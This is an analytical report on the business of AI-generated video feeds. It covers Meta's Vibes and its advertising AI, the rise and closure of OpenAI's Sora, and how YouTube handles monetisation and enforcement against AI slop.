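Meta's main attempt at a feed of AI-generated content is Vibes, which it launched in September 2025 inside the Meta AI app and which shows only AI-generated videos. Users can make a clip from scratch or remix somebody else's by changing its music or visual style. They can then post it to Vibes, send it to a friend or publish it on Instagram and Facebook, according to ContentGrip's *Meta spins off Vibes as a standalone app for AI-generated videos*. Vibes can therefore supply videos to Meta's larger feeds even if few people watch Vibes itself.

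Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that retention was "looking good so far" and that usage was growing quickly from week to week. Susan Li, the finance chief, said people had created over 20 billion images with Meta's products, and that image and video creation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since Vibes launched. These figures give little information about Vibes' audience, because Meta did not say how much people had been creating before the increase, and the 20 billion images include everything made with its tools, whether or not anyone else saw it.

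In February 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Social Media Today likened it to a TikTok in which every clip is AI-generated. According to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*, Meta said that the feed's strong early results justified the test but that it does not share specific numbers.

The February test is the last clear public news of Vibes. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned Vibes on the July 2026 call, although Zuckerberg had said nine months earlier that he looked forward to "ramping up the growth of Vibes". OpenAI's similar app, Sora, had closed by then. Executives usually quote good audience figures when they have them, so the silence may mean that Vibes had none to report, though there could be other reasons.

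Meta has kept releasing other creation tools. In August 2026 it made Pocket, a "vibe coding" app in which people describe a piece of software and AI writes it, available across the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). The team behind the app Gizmo, whom Meta had hired in March, built Pocket, and Gizmo shut down the day Pocket launched. This fits the approach Zuckerberg described in July, when he said he expected AI to make new apps much easier to build and that Meta would use its recommendation systems to find people who might like them.

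### How an AI-generated post would earn money

Meta's plan starts with a creation tool. A user types an instruction into Vibes or another app, and Meta pays for the computing that turns it into a picture or video. Meta usually earns nothing directly from this, though it has begun to sell subscriptions that include AI features. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* that Meta launched one called Meta One in the summer of 2026 and extended its paid options in August.

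The recommendation system then has to find an audience for the result. A new clip has no likes or viewing history, so the system must rank it by its content. By July 2026 a large language model was processing every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short-video section, and recording features such as topic and tone. Meta also said that its largest ranking models could now identify high-quality new Reels as soon as people created them. More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier.

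Meta built these recommendation systems for posts of every kind, but they matter more as AI-generated content multiplies, because Meta benefits from extra clips only if its software can find the few that suit each viewer. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that improvements in recommendation would become "even more leveraged" as the volume of AI-created content grew.

Finally, if the clip keeps the viewer scrolling, she reaches another ad, and the advertiser pays for that place in the feed regardless of what she watched before it. In October 2025, Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $50 billion a year.

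Meta gains only the extra time people spend in the app, which can be much less than the time they spend on AI-generated clips. Suppose someone watches 60 minutes of video a day before Meta adds AI-generated clips, and then spends six minutes a day on the clips. If five of those minutes would otherwise have gone to other videos, her total rises to 61 minutes, and Meta has 1.7 percent more time to fill with ads. If the clips irritate her and she leaves two minutes earlier than before, Meta has 3.3 percent less, even though she watched some of them.

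To measure the gain, Meta would have to withhold AI-generated posts from a random group of users and compare the group's total viewing time with everyone else's. It evidently can run such tests. In July 2026 it credited one change in how it ranks Reels with a 0.15 percent rise in the number of Instagram sessions, an effect too small to detect reliably without a controlled comparison.

### AI in advertising

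When Meta's executives describe returns on AI, they mostly mean advertising and ranking. These uses are easy to confuse with AI-generated content because the company uses similar models, and sometimes the same brand name, for all of them.

| Use of AI | How it could raise revenue | What Meta has published |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts | People stay longer | Double-digit growth in time on Instagram, "largely" from better recommendations |
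| Choosing which ad to show | More sales per ad, so advertisers pay more | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Making ads | Cheaper and better ads, so businesses advertise more | Over 9 million small businesses use at least one tool |
| Making posts for the feed | People stay longer | 20 billion images created, but no figure for extra viewing time |

AI-generated content can succeed much more easily as an ad than as an ordinary post. The advertiser has already paid to place the ad in the feed, and it succeeds if a small proportion of viewers convert, meaning that they take an action the advertiser wants, such as buying something. Users who dislike AI-generated pictures may still buy a product shown in one. An ordinary post has no paid placement, so it has to hold people's attention by itself.

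Meta also uses different models to create ads and to choose which ads each person sees, and neither use gives people more to watch. Muse Image can produce several versions of a business's ad and improve them in response to the business's comments. Other software chooses an ad for a particular person by estimating how likely that person is to respond. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta began using a language model to analyze ads and a user's preferences together, instead of scoring each possible ad separately.

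The amount of advertising handled by Advantage+, Meta's group of automated advertising tools, overstates how much revenue the tools add. They choose audiences, placements and budgets and can also produce the ads. The fully automated products were handling over $60 billion of advertising a year in October 2025 and over $75 billion by July 2026. Over the same period, Meta's annual ad revenue, estimated as four times the latest quarter's, rose from about $200 billion to $238 billion, so the automated share rose only from about 30 to 32 percent. Much of the money spent through the automated products would have reached Meta anyway through campaigns that advertisers set up by hand.

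In October 2026 Meta said that businesses that followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions at the same cost per conversion. EconoTimes reported that they also increased their ad spending by 9 percent compared with similar businesses that didn't use the recommendations. The businesses chose whether to follow the advice, so some of the difference may reflect how actively they manage their advertising.

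### Are the investments paying off?

When Meta published its results for the third quarter of 2026, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." He had made the same claim in July, citing ad revenue that was growing by more dollars than any other company's. Meta's revenue has grown quickly, but its costs have grown faster.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
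| Ad impressions, change on a year earlier | +14% | +14% | +10% |
| Price per ad, change on a year earlier | +10% | +12% | +14% |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $42.0 billion | $51.6 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $18.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

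In the latest quarter, Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion for a settlement with American states over the effects of social media on teenagers. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is 11 percent more than a year earlier. Even without the charge, costs would have risen by 36 percent, while revenue rose by 26 percent.

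Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, up from $30.0 billion a year earlier. These figures are calculated by adding capital expenditure back to free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in equipment and buildings. Capital expenditure, mostly for servers and data centres, rose by 80 percent over the same period and used up all of this cash. At the start of the year Meta (2026) expected to invest $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. By October it had raised the range to $135 billion to $145 billion.

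A data centre can earn money for many years, so a year of negative or very low cash flow doesn't make the investment a mistake. Most of the spending isn't for AI-generated posts. Zuckerberg said in July that the computing power would go to model training, Meta's existing apps, personal agents and business customers, and that Meta had received offers to rent some of it for well above what it had paid. Meta doesn't disclose how much of the total goes to generating content, so outsiders can't calculate the return on that spending.

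Time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Li attributed this mostly to better recommendations in the main feed and Reels. Time spent watching video on Facebook grew by 9 percent worldwide and by over 10 percent in the United States and Canada, where she credited improvements in ranking. She did not credit AI-generated posts with any of the growth.

Her explanation doesn't rule out a contribution from AI-generated posts. Better ranking shows people more of what they will watch, and some of that is now AI-generated, whether with Meta's tools or someone else's. If better ranking leads someone to spend an extra minute watching an AI-generated clip, that minute counts as a gain from ranking. Meta does not appear to have published an estimate of the time or revenue that AI-generated posts add. EconoTimes noted that in October Meta also didn't say how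 much of its revenue growth came from AI of any kind.

Ad impressions are an indirect test of whether AI-generated posts are greatly increasing the time people spend in Meta's apps, since more time should give Meta more places for ads. Impression growth slowed through 2026, from 19 percent year over year in the first quarter to 10 percent in the third, according to Meta (2026). Growth in impressions per person fell from 11 percent in the second quarter to about 7 percent in the third. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, called the slowdown "a little strange" because Meta had been adding places to show ads.

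Slower growth in impressions makes a large hidden benefit from AI-generated posts less likely, but it does not prove that viewing time is growing more slowly, because Meta can choose to show fewer ads per minute. In the third quarter, rising prices contributed more to revenue growth than rising impressions did, the reverse of a year earlier. Either better ad selection or a strong economy would produce that pattern, and in July Li cited both, along with exchange rates, as reasons for higher prices.

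One of the AI gains Meta reported in October was that the Muse models could process content more cheaply in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). An offline evaluation runs a model on stored data, without changing what users see. The models processed posts so that other software could classify or rank them, so even a large saving would not show whether there is demand for AI-generated posts.

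### Paid spam and unwelcome images

Critics of the plan can point to the early spread of AI-generated content on Facebook. In 2024 Renée DiResta of Stanford and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some belonged to spammers or scammers, while others seemed only to be gathering followers. One image drew about 40 million views and was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. The feed recommended such images to people who did not follow the pages, and many commenters didn't seem to realise the images were artificial.

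404 Media reported in August 2024 that Facebook was paying for some of this material. Its bonus programme paid creators whose posts drew a lot of engagement, and people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were mass-producing AI images to earn the bonuses. Some also taught the method in online videos.

Bonuses meant to attract good creators become an incentive for spam when content takes almost no work to make. Suppose a bonus programme pays $50 for a picture that becomes popular, and one picture in 500 does. Somebody who spends an hour on each picture earns an average of ten cents an hour and gives up. The same person using a generator to make 500 pictures a day earns an average of $50 a day, which is a good income in many countries. Facebook then has to filter out 499 failures for each success, and it can't be sure its users were glad to see the picture that succeeded.

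The plan to personalise content has also drawn objections because it uses other people's faces. On July 7, 2026, Meta released Muse Image together with a feature that let users type the username of any adult's public Instagram account and create pictures from its photos. Meta included these accounts by default and did not notify their owners, according to IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026). Privacy advocates, talent agencies and actors' unions objected, and a senior Indian official said the government was prepared to examine whether the feature was legal. Meta withdrew the feature within three days, saying that it had "missed the mark", but kept Muse Image available.

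Pictures of people the user knows or admires are probably among the most appealing things an image generator could add to Instagram, and a company without Instagram's photographs would struggle to match them. The reaction shows that Meta can't freely use these photographs to generate images, even when their owners have made them public.

Reviewers had also doubted that people would want a feed without real people in it. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) asked whether TikTok's formula could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. By August 2026 almost every large platform was considering restrictions on AI-generated content, and *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) concluded that the companies had overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. That may be true of features people notice and complain about, but complaints are a poor measure of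 viewing. The pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied attracted enormous audiences with pictures that critics ridiculed.

### Rules on originality and controls over the feed

Meta has responded to spam on Facebook mainly by penalising copying. In July 2025 it announced that accounts which repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text without meaningful changes would temporarily be unable to earn money on Facebook, and that all their posts would be shown to fewer people. The company said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of that year.

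These rules only partly address AI slop. They apply to someone who reposts a popular video, perhaps with an AI-generated voice added. But a spammer who used to steal photographs can comply with a rule against copying by generating new pictures, which aren't copies of anyone's post, however little effort they took.

Meta also gives people more control over what they see. On Instagram's "Your Algo" page, users can describe in ordinary language what they want more or less of, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". In July 2026 Li said that over 80 percent of the people who engaged with it kept using it, but did not say how many people that was. Users could presumably ask for fewer AI-generated videos, but this would work only as well as Meta can recognise them, and it would not help the many people who never open the page.

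Some competitors have introduced restrictions specific to AI. Pinterest lets users limit the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds, and Snapchat has said it will stop recommending videos made entirely by AI in Spotlight, its short-video section, according to Hutchinson. Instagram lets people opt out of letting others remix their posts with AI, which protects the person who posted but doesn't change what anyone else sees.

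A rule like Snapchat's would be awkward for Meta because it would also exclude the output of Vibes and Muse Video from recommendations. Li's stated aim is to use AI to surface fresh, high-quality posts and "reduce the share of low-quality content", which would still allow AI-generated posts that people enjoy. But quality is hard to measure. Meta told investors that reshares and time spent are strong signs that it has matched a post to the right person, but Facebook's most successful AI spam also drew many reactions and shares.

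## OpenAI's Sora: a rival feed that closed within seven months

OpenAI released its AI video app, Sora, on September 30, 2025, a week after Meta released Vibes. Unlike Meta, which could promote Vibes to the billions of people already using its apps, OpenAI had no social network. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and it did so on April 26. Sora is the best-documented attempt so far to turn a popular creation tool into a rival feed.

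### A feed full of friends' faces

Sora users typed a description and received a ten-second video a few minutes later, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal report by Jin and Toonkel (2026). Other people could watch the video in a scrolling feed and remix it. Users could also record a short video of themselves once and then appear in any scene they described, a feature OpenAI called "cameos". They could let others use their likeness too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so and soon appeared in many absurd videos.

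The Sora team had not expected cameos to matter so much, but in internal tests they took over the feed within days, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. OpenAI then released the app by invitation so that people would join with their friends. The app was at first available only on iPhones in the United States and Canada, and its feed favoured friends' posts over strangers', O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*.

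OpenAI also designed the feed to get people to create videos instead of just watching them. The team told Sequoia that nearly all users made a video on their first day, and that 70 percent did so when they came back. These company figures don't include how many people came back.

OpenAI launched Sora before deciding how to make money from it. In October 2025, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more clips than it had expected, many for very small audiences. OpenAI began by charging heavy users. According to Particle.news' *Sora’s Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate*, users got 30 free videos a day and could buy about ten more for $4.

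Altman also promised to share some revenue with the owners of characters that people put in their videos. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, imagined owners charging extra for cameos of popular characters and people, part of what OpenAI was calling a "Sora economy", according to The Decoder. Advertising, the usual way to fund a feed, would have required brands willing to appear beside these videos. Marketers who spoke to Digiday for *The synthetic scroll has arrived with Meta’s Vibes and OpenAI’s Sora* were curious but nervous. According to the article, users had within days generated videos of Tupac Shakur and Pikachu without permission.

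### Thompson's comparison of Sora, Vibes and YouTube

Incumbents had reason to fear that the company with the best creation tool would also win the audience. Instagram had grown that way, starting with photo filters and becoming a social network. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson compared the new AI video products using the rule of thumb that 90 percent of an online service's users only consume, 9 percent edit or share, and 1 percent create. He thought YouTube was making tools for the 1 percent, OpenAI was serving the 9 percent, and Meta had built Vibes for the 90 percent. He called Sora "a parlor trick" and preferred Vibes.

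The first week's download charts changed Thompson's mind, because far more people wanted Sora. He decided he had underestimated how many people would enjoy making videos, perhaps because he already writes and records for a living. He wondered whether the rule described human nature or only the difficulty of making things. If it was the difficulty, a tool that removed it could turn many viewers into creators.

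Thompson also thought Meta had left room for an app about friends by moving Instagram towards videos from strangers. Friends' posts had often been dull, in his view, and Sora could make them entertaining. He considered this a case of disruption, in which a newcomer meets a need that the incumbent has stopped serving. He also thought Meta's AI models were not as good as OpenAI's, though he conceded that generated video was very expensive.

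His revised view implied that people would keep making videos once it was easy, and would return because of their friends. Neither happened on a large scale. The original rule of thumb was more accurate, since most people who tried Sora soon stopped. But this does little to show that he was right to prefer Vibes at first, because Meta has published no audience figures for it.

### Many downloads, few regular users

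Two research firms, Appfigures and Sensor Tower, estimated how many people downloaded the app. Broderick and Bumas published the Appfigures estimates in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, and Hayden Field of The Verge (2026) published Sensor Tower's.

| Month | Appfigures | Sensor Tower |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (iPhone only) | 2.7 million | 4.8 million |
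| November 2025 | 3.3 million | 6.1 million |
| December 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | – | 2.1 million |
| February 2026 | – | 1.4 million |
| March 2026 (incomplete) | – | 1.1 million |

The two estimates differ by almost a factor of two in the first two months, so neither is reliable as an exact count. iPhone downloads fell from 2.7 million to 1.9 million in November, but the monthly total doesn't show this decline because the Android version launched that month and added 1.4 million downloads by Appfigures' count. Sensor Tower's figures fell by three-quarters between November and February, even as OpenAI was opening the app to new countries.

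Day-30 retention, the share of new users still using an app 30 days after installing it, is a better measure of the app's audience than downloads, which can reflect curiosity. In *State of Consumer AI 2025*, an annual review from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Moore and Moore (2025) cited a Sensor Tower estimate of under 8 percent for Sora, compared with over 30 percent for the best consumer apps. They considered Sora a success as a creative tool, with more than 12 million downloads, but less successful as a social app.

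Jin and Toonkel reported estimates from another firm, Similarweb, that Sora's users peaked at about a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. They did not say whether these were daily or monthly users. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, gives a figure of about 5 million monthly users in *Why Sora failed*, so Similarweb's figure is probably daily. All these numbers are outside estimates, but they all indicate that few of the people who tried the app made a habit of it.

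### What the videos cost

The most widely repeated estimate of Sora's cost is $15 million a day, which Forbes calculated in the autumn of 2025. Forbes started from a estimate by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, of about $1.30 for a ten-second clip. He assumed that each clip took 40 minutes of total graphics chip time, split across four chips running at once, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour. Windows Central quotes Forbes as saying that OpenAI charged developers $1 for the same clip, so either OpenAI was selling at a loss or the estimate is somewhat high.

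The daily total is much less certain, because it also depends on how many clips people made. At $1.30 each, $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips. If Sora had a million daily users at its peak, they would have had to make more than 11 each, on average. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* warned that the estimate relied on "several moving targets", but Sacra later repeated it as fact.

Jin and Toonkel reported a loss of roughly $1 million a day, citing one anonymous source familiar with the matter. That would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The figure fits the estimates of Sora's audience much better, but it would still have been a large loss for such a small app. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* cites Appfigures estimates that users spent $1.4 million in the app altogether, including $540,000 in December,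 its best month, or about $17,000 a day. These estimates would not include ChatGPT subscriptions that people bought partly to use Sora.

OpenAI may have lost money even on paying customers. It charged $4 for ten extra clips, or 40 cents each, less than a third of the $1.30 that Mathivanan estimated each clip cost. Many clips also had too few viewers for advertising to cover their cost. At $4 per thousand views, the rate in the earlier break-even example, a $1.30 clip needs 325 views to break even, and Altman had said that many clips were for very few people.

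The design of the feed made this worse. Suppose 100 people open the app and 70 of them make one clip each, in line with OpenAI's figure for returning users. At $1.30 a clip, generation costs $91. If only one person made a clip and the rest watched it, generation would cost $1.30. An ordinary feed can afford its audience because most people only watch, which costs the platform little. OpenAI encouraged people to make clips, which costs much more. A month after launch, Peebles called the economics "completely unsustainable".

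### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI to let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The agreement could give Sora a feature that Instagram and TikTok did not have. It covered animated characters, creatures and masked figures such as Darth Vader, but no actors' faces or voices. Disney would show some of the videos on Disney+ and become a major customer of OpenAI.

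Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, rights to buy more shares later. Accounts differ on what OpenAI would pay for the characters. The AI newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* that OpenAI would compensate Disney for using the characters at an undisclosed rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee. Both reports could be right if the warrants were the compensation.

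The companies still had to negotiate binding contracts, and they never completed the deal. In February Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. Disney also expected to start using a business version of Sora in the spring for marketing and special effects. According to Jin and Toonkel, many Disney executives learned of Sora's closure less than an hour before the public did. Disney never made its investment, and a source told Axios that "no money ever changed hands" (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

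It remains unsettled whether AI companies will pay the owners of films and characters for licences. The Disney agreement had seemed to show that one would, but it collapsed when OpenAI gave up video for reasons that had little to do with Disney's terms. Disney's investment could have covered Sora's losses of $1 million a day for nearly three years, but OpenAI evidently preferred to use the chips for other work.

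### From closure to a possible revival

The decision seems to have been sudden. TechInformed reported that OpenAI had added longer clips for developers on March 12 and a video editor on March 19, only days before announcing the closure. Seven weeks earlier, Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications, had said that Sora was "really nailing creation" (Heath, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). Simo later told staff that the company had to avoid being "distracted by side quests" and concentrate on tools for work.

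OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on April 26. It scheduled the API, which let other companies' software use the model, to close on September 24. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* told customers they could spend their remaining credits on Codex, the company's coding tool.

The Sora model may return without the feed. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers as software or a service. Peebles founded the start-up with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, adds that OpenAI would receive shares in the company. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI companies usually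 guard these closely. Professional filmmakers might pay the full cost of a clip, and the start-up wouldn't need to build an audience for it.

### Why OpenAI gave up

OpenAI says it needed the computing power elsewhere. It was weeks from finishing a new AI model, code-named Spud, and wanted chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Anthropic was ahead in that market, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI also cancelled training of a video model for ChatGPT after working out the cost. This fits Thompson's argument that the real cost of using chips for a task is the other work they could have done.

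But every leading AI company was short of chips, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that Google and xAI carried on with video. Both had a platform for distributing the clips, since Google owns YouTube and xAI's chatbot is built into the social network X. The shortage explains why OpenAI had to cut something that spring, but Sora's weak retention better explains why it cut video, since executives would have found it much harder to abandon an app with a growing audience.

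OpenAI needed users who stayed and either paid more or mostly watched clips instead of making them. Better retention alone would not have saved Sora, because if four times as many users had stayed and kept making clips at the same rate, OpenAI would have paid for four times as many clips.

Sora ran into copyright trouble early. At first, users made videos of famous characters and people with few restrictions, including many of Martin Luther King Jr., whose estate complained. OpenAI then tightened its rules, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says this "killed some of the interest". By October, angry users had helped bring the app's rating down to 2.9 stars out of five, according to Slashdot. Heath reported that OpenAI had also "hit many brick walls" when it sought content deals. The new rules probably drove some people away, but they arrived just as the novelty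 was wearing off, and the download figures don't show the effect of each separately.

The lack of an existing network is harder to measure and may have mattered more. Sora was built around friends, but it had perhaps half a million users worldwide, so most people's friends weren't on it and the app was dull for them. A user with a funny clip could post it on Instagram or TikTok and reach the people they knew. OpenAI made reposting easy, and Broderick and Bumas describe each repost as free publicity for Sora, even though the views went to its rivals. Instagram's early users also shared their posts on other networks, and Instagram still built its own, but most of Sora's users left before OpenAI could build one.

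Sora was also no longer the best tool. When OpenAI announced the closure, Sora's more advanced version ranked 19th on a leaderboard of video generators, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, according to *The Batch*'s *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. People who wanted to make AI videos for TikTok no longer had much reason to start in Sora.

### Do AI-only feeds hold an audience?

Sora is evidence that millions of people will try an entirely AI-generated feed, but that very few will keep using it in the form OpenAI offered. It is weaker evidence about AI-only feeds in general. People came to Sora to make videos as well as to watch them, and OpenAI never published how much time they spent on each. Someone who stopped because they ran out of ideas for clips would look the same in the retention figures as someone who was bored by the feed.

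The app's numbers also leave out people who watched Sora videos elsewhere. Reposts on Instagram and YouTube drew millions of views in the first weeks, so the videos probably had a much larger audience than the app did. That interest faded too. Broderick and Bumas found only 20 YouTube videos tagged #sora or #sora2 that reached a million views in the first half of December, and one popular Instagram account devoted to Sora clips had stopped posting after a few weeks. A hashtag search misses clips whose posters didn't tag them as Sora videos, which may be the ones that blend best into an ordinary feed.

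So Sora's closure is weak evidence about demand for AI-generated videos mixed in with human ones, which Kapwing's counts suggest are common on TikTok. Meta's Vibes would be a better test of an entirely AI-generated feed because it has plenty of potential viewers. The nearest public figure for its audience is a Sensor Tower estimate, cited by Moore and Moore, that 4.2 million people a day were using the Meta AI app in mid-December 2025. The app contains both Vibes and Meta's chatbot, and the estimate does not separate their users.

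## YouTube and TikTok: paying for, labelling and limiting AI video

YouTube and TikTok already have the large audiences that Sora never attracted. Both companies give creators AI tools and restrict what people do with AI. YouTube relies heavily on refusing to share revenue with channels it considers repetitive or manipulative. TikTok's published measures focus on labelling AI-generated video and letting viewers choose how much of it they see.

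### How AI video earns money on YouTube

YouTube pays creators in its Partner Program 55 percent of the ad revenue from their long videos. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, YouTube pools the ad revenue, divides the creators' part of the pool according to views, and pays each creator 45 percent of their allocation. It has used these terms since it began sharing Shorts ad revenue in 2023.

The terms are the same whichever company's software a creator uses. MPR News (2025) described a student named Garilao who spends one or two hours on each video. He draws the characters with ChatGPT and animates them with the video generator Kling, so YouTube pays nothing to generate the videos. In his best month he made $9,000, more than a year's pay in the kind of entry-level job he expected after graduating.

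Google also has its own AI tools to promote. YouTube offers creators Veo, Google's video generator, and Dream Screen, which makes AI backgrounds for Shorts. Making these clips uses Google's computing power, but Google also receives the creators' prompts.

In a January 2026 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a top priority for the year and promised support for good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

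### The conflict of interest

More uploads give the ranking software more to choose from, but the benefit of each extra video shrinks quickly. Suppose each video's appeal to a viewer is a random number between 0 and 1, and the software can always find the best one. The best of n videos then scores n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.99 for 99 videos and 0.995 for 199. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, so doubling the supply would do little for someone with common tastes, though it could do more for someone interested in a subject that few videos cover.

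A bad video can cost YouTube more than it earns. A viewer who feels cheated may close the app, and an advertiser who dislikes one channel may spend less on all of them. YouTube warns in its payment rules that every creator's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust. The uploader bears very little of that loss, so creators have reason to upload more low-quality videos than is good for YouTube. Jason Koebler of 404 Media told MPR News that mass-produced AI slop was crushing other creators, and YouTube depends on those creators for much of what its viewers come to see.

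On YouTube, as on Facebook, popularity isn't a reliable sign of quality. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used artificial news presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. One of its channels announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Children are a particular concern because they have little impulse control and may not recognise what is artificial. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from 200 organisations about AI slop, and on an estimate by the advocacy group Fairplay that the top AI slop channels aimed at children had earned over $4.25 million.

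### What YouTube refuses to pay for

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and said it covered mass-produced videos. YouTube described these as videos that look as if they came from a template, with little variation, or that are easy to replicate at scale. One example it gave was AI-generated videos made from generic templates. PPC Land reported at the time that using AI did not in itself make a channel ineligible.

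A year later YouTube replaced the single category with three:

- **Generic or repetitive content** includes slideshows with little commentary and stories that put the same characters through the same events again and again.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content** includes emotional formulas, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, and unrelated AI clips joined together to shock viewers.
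- **AI personas on sensitive topics** include an artificial "doctor" giving medical advice or an artificial podcast host recommending investments.

YouTube called this a clarification, but the written rule changed. The June 2026 version didn't mention AI personas, and it accepted a channel if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. The new version drops that test and requires each video to have creative, educational or other value. YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, said he was not announcing "any kind of a new policy", according to Net Influencer. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) likewise reported that creators would not lose money for new reasons. YouTube's reviewers may already have applied the stricter standard, but creators could not have learned it from the old page.

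The rule applies to whole channels, so a few bad videos can cost a creator the income from all the others. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and those with the most watch time. YouTube still allows creators to use AI for editing scripts, making backgrounds or visualising a character they invented. Reviewers can check fairly easily whether two videos are nearly identical, but "creative value" is a matter of judgement.

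Some people who make videos without AI say the campaign against slop has hurt them too. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from "faceless" creators, who never appear on camera, that YouTube's recommendations now favour visible hosts. YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate how much a video felt like AI slop on a five-point scale. A video with a human narrator and stock footage might score badly. Constantin also raised the possibility that Google would use the answers to improve its own video models, including Veo.

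YouTube permits AI video and judges it by quality, but its rule for music depends on whether a song is fully AI-generated. On December 4, 2026, it announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. Quality doesn't affect whether a song qualifies. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, explained that subscribers' money should go to the people who make the music. YouTube depends on record companies for its catalogue, and excluding AI tracks leaves more of the subscription money for their artists.

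Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, pointed out that YouTube will now have to decide what counts as fully AI-generated. Somebody who writes the lyrics and generates everything else is a hard case. YouTube also announced a tool that searches the site for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can leave a match up or ask YouTube to remove it.

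### Removing whole channels

YouTube has gone beyond withholding payment and shut down some channels. In December 2025 it terminated Screen Culture and KH Studio, which had drawn over a billion views with fake film trailers made partly with AI, according to the OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).

Kapwing then checked its list of the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers and found that 16 had gone. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Net Influencer reported that 11 had disappeared and five still existed but had no videos. An outsider can't always tell whether YouTube or the owner emptied a channel. Tubefilter (2026) later put the total at 18 or more and said that AI slop remained common on YouTube.

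Kapwing estimated that the 16 channels had earned $9.8 million a year, using the midpoints of the wide ranges that the statistics site Social Blade publishes. If creators received about half of the advertising revenue, YouTube's share was also roughly $10 million a year. That is a negligible sum for Google, and YouTube probably lost less than that by removing the channels, because viewers would have spent some of the time on other YouTube videos. The removals therefore show that YouTube will give up small amounts of revenue to protect its reputation, but they are little evidence of what it would do if AI slop became a large part of its business.

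Automated enforcement removes many more channels. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a Google system that terminated the channels in six months. Google reported that it later reversed less than 1 percent of the decisions, and that checking a cluster of channels took 32 percent less time than with human review. When spammers switch to a new video generator, engineers can update the system by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

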